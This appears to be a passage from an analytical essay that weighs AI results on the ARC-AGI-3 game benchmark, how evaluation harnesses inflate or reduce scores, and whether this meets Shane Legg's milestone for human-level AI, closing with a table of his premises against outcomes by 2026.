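A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and passes on its moves. The standard harness lets the model keep the notes it writes for itself but discards the rest of its reasoning after each move. In tests on the public games, OpenAI found that this made GPT-5.6 Sol work out the game again every turn. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and summarised the record instead of cutting it, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

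The Provider Adapter harness gives Astra both of these advantages. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that with this harness Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7%, far higher than its best result with the standard harness.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains how reports, including TNW's own, misused these results by comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness. A fair comparison uses Astra's 62.7% on the same standard harness as Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large improvement for two models released in the same year.

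Both harnesses are defensible. People remember their thoughts between moves, so a harness that erases the AI's thoughts puts it at a strange disadvantage. ARC Prize replies that a future AGI should be able to cope with only its own notes, and that a common harness is the only fair way to compare companies. The size of the difference suggests that memory, at least within one game, was a large part of the problem, and that ordinary software can provide that memory.

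Harnesses built specifically for these games are less informative. In the original paper, one such harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The developers of Strands Agents claim 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with their harness. That score is hard to compare with the official 30.16% unless the games were the same, because the foundation has shown that a program can score 100% on the public set by replaying human moves.

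### Has AI reached Legg's milestone?

Astra's results cover an impressive range. It learnt the rules of dozens of unfamiliar games and played them efficiently. In its notes it invented a shorthand for the positions of objects and the moves it planned. When researchers let it run code, it wrote search algorithms for particular games, including a maze solver it later extended to handle moving guards. This is close to the combination of a learned model and search that Legg thought AI needed.

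The benchmark demands less perception than he described. The games wait for each move, and in the official tests the model receives each frame as text, so it doesn't have to interpret moving images. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes a rough check on how much the grids add to the difficulty. Researchers rewrote five of the public games as short strings of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored under 1% on the original benchmark, finished every level. They couldn't reproduce the spatial puzzles exactly, and finishing a level is easier than finishing it in few moves. But the result suggests that models had more trouble with spatial reasoning than with working out rules.

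Transfer between games is the larger gap. *VISTA* (2026) describes how the levels within a game share rules and add new ones, so a player must carry knowledge from level to level. Little carries over between games, because the foundation wanted each one to be new. It treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and be less than half as long as two separate programs. A good test of Legg's milestone would instead give a machine related games in sequence and check whether it learnt the tenth faster than the first.

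Astra plays a new game well, so in a broad sense it must be transferring something it learnt elsewhere, but we don't know how different its training was from the game. Developers can generate large numbers of similar games and train on them. The foundation suspects this happened with its earlier puzzles, because Gemini 3 Deep Think used their colour code in its reasoning without having been told it.

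Other games fill some of the gaps. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen, and in another demonstration it won a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended. SIMA 2 can follow instructions in games it has never seen. But the internet is full of advice on Pokémon, and none of these examples measures whether experience with one new game helps with the next.

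AI had reached much of Legg's milestone by September 2026, though no single test covers all of it. If we count the milestone as reached, his answer implies human-level AI by about 2031. But ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI, and it points out that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world.

### Premises and outcomes

In the table, "date" means the forecast of AGI around 2025 to 2030, and "plan" means the attempt to reach it with brain-inspired algorithms, reinforcement learning and agents in simulated worlds.

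| Premise | Prediction | Outcome by October 2026 | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power grows exponentially | 10¹⁸ FLOPS by 2020, 10²⁰ before 2030 | First target two years late; an AI cluster reached the second in 2024 at lower precision | Date |
| Data outgrows human experience | Developers train on more than a lifetime of data in the 2020s | True for text, doubtful for sight and sound | Date, weakly, since Legg described this only in 2023 |
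| Growing computation and data encourage better algorithms | Researchers find algorithms that keep improving with scale | The transformer appeared in 2017 | Date |
| Machine learning can replace the cortex | Good enough models by about 2019 | Language models did much of the abstract work, but not the perception | Date |
| Neuroscience can supply missing algorithms | Discoveries about the brain lead to AGI designs | Old ideas helped, but newer discoveries contributed little | Neither |
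| Agents should learn from reward | Reinforcement learning produces general agents | Works well on models that have first learnt from text | Plan, in part |
| Understanding comes from acting in a world | Models that only read won't understand it | Language models learnt far more from text than the founders expected | Neither |
| One system can soon combine basic senses, movement and language | Proto-AGI by the end of 2019 | Gato in 2022, without sound | Date, weakly |
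| A machine that learns many games and transfers between them is close to AGI | AGI within about five years of the milestone | Much of the milestone reached in 2026, but no good test of transfer | Neither yet |
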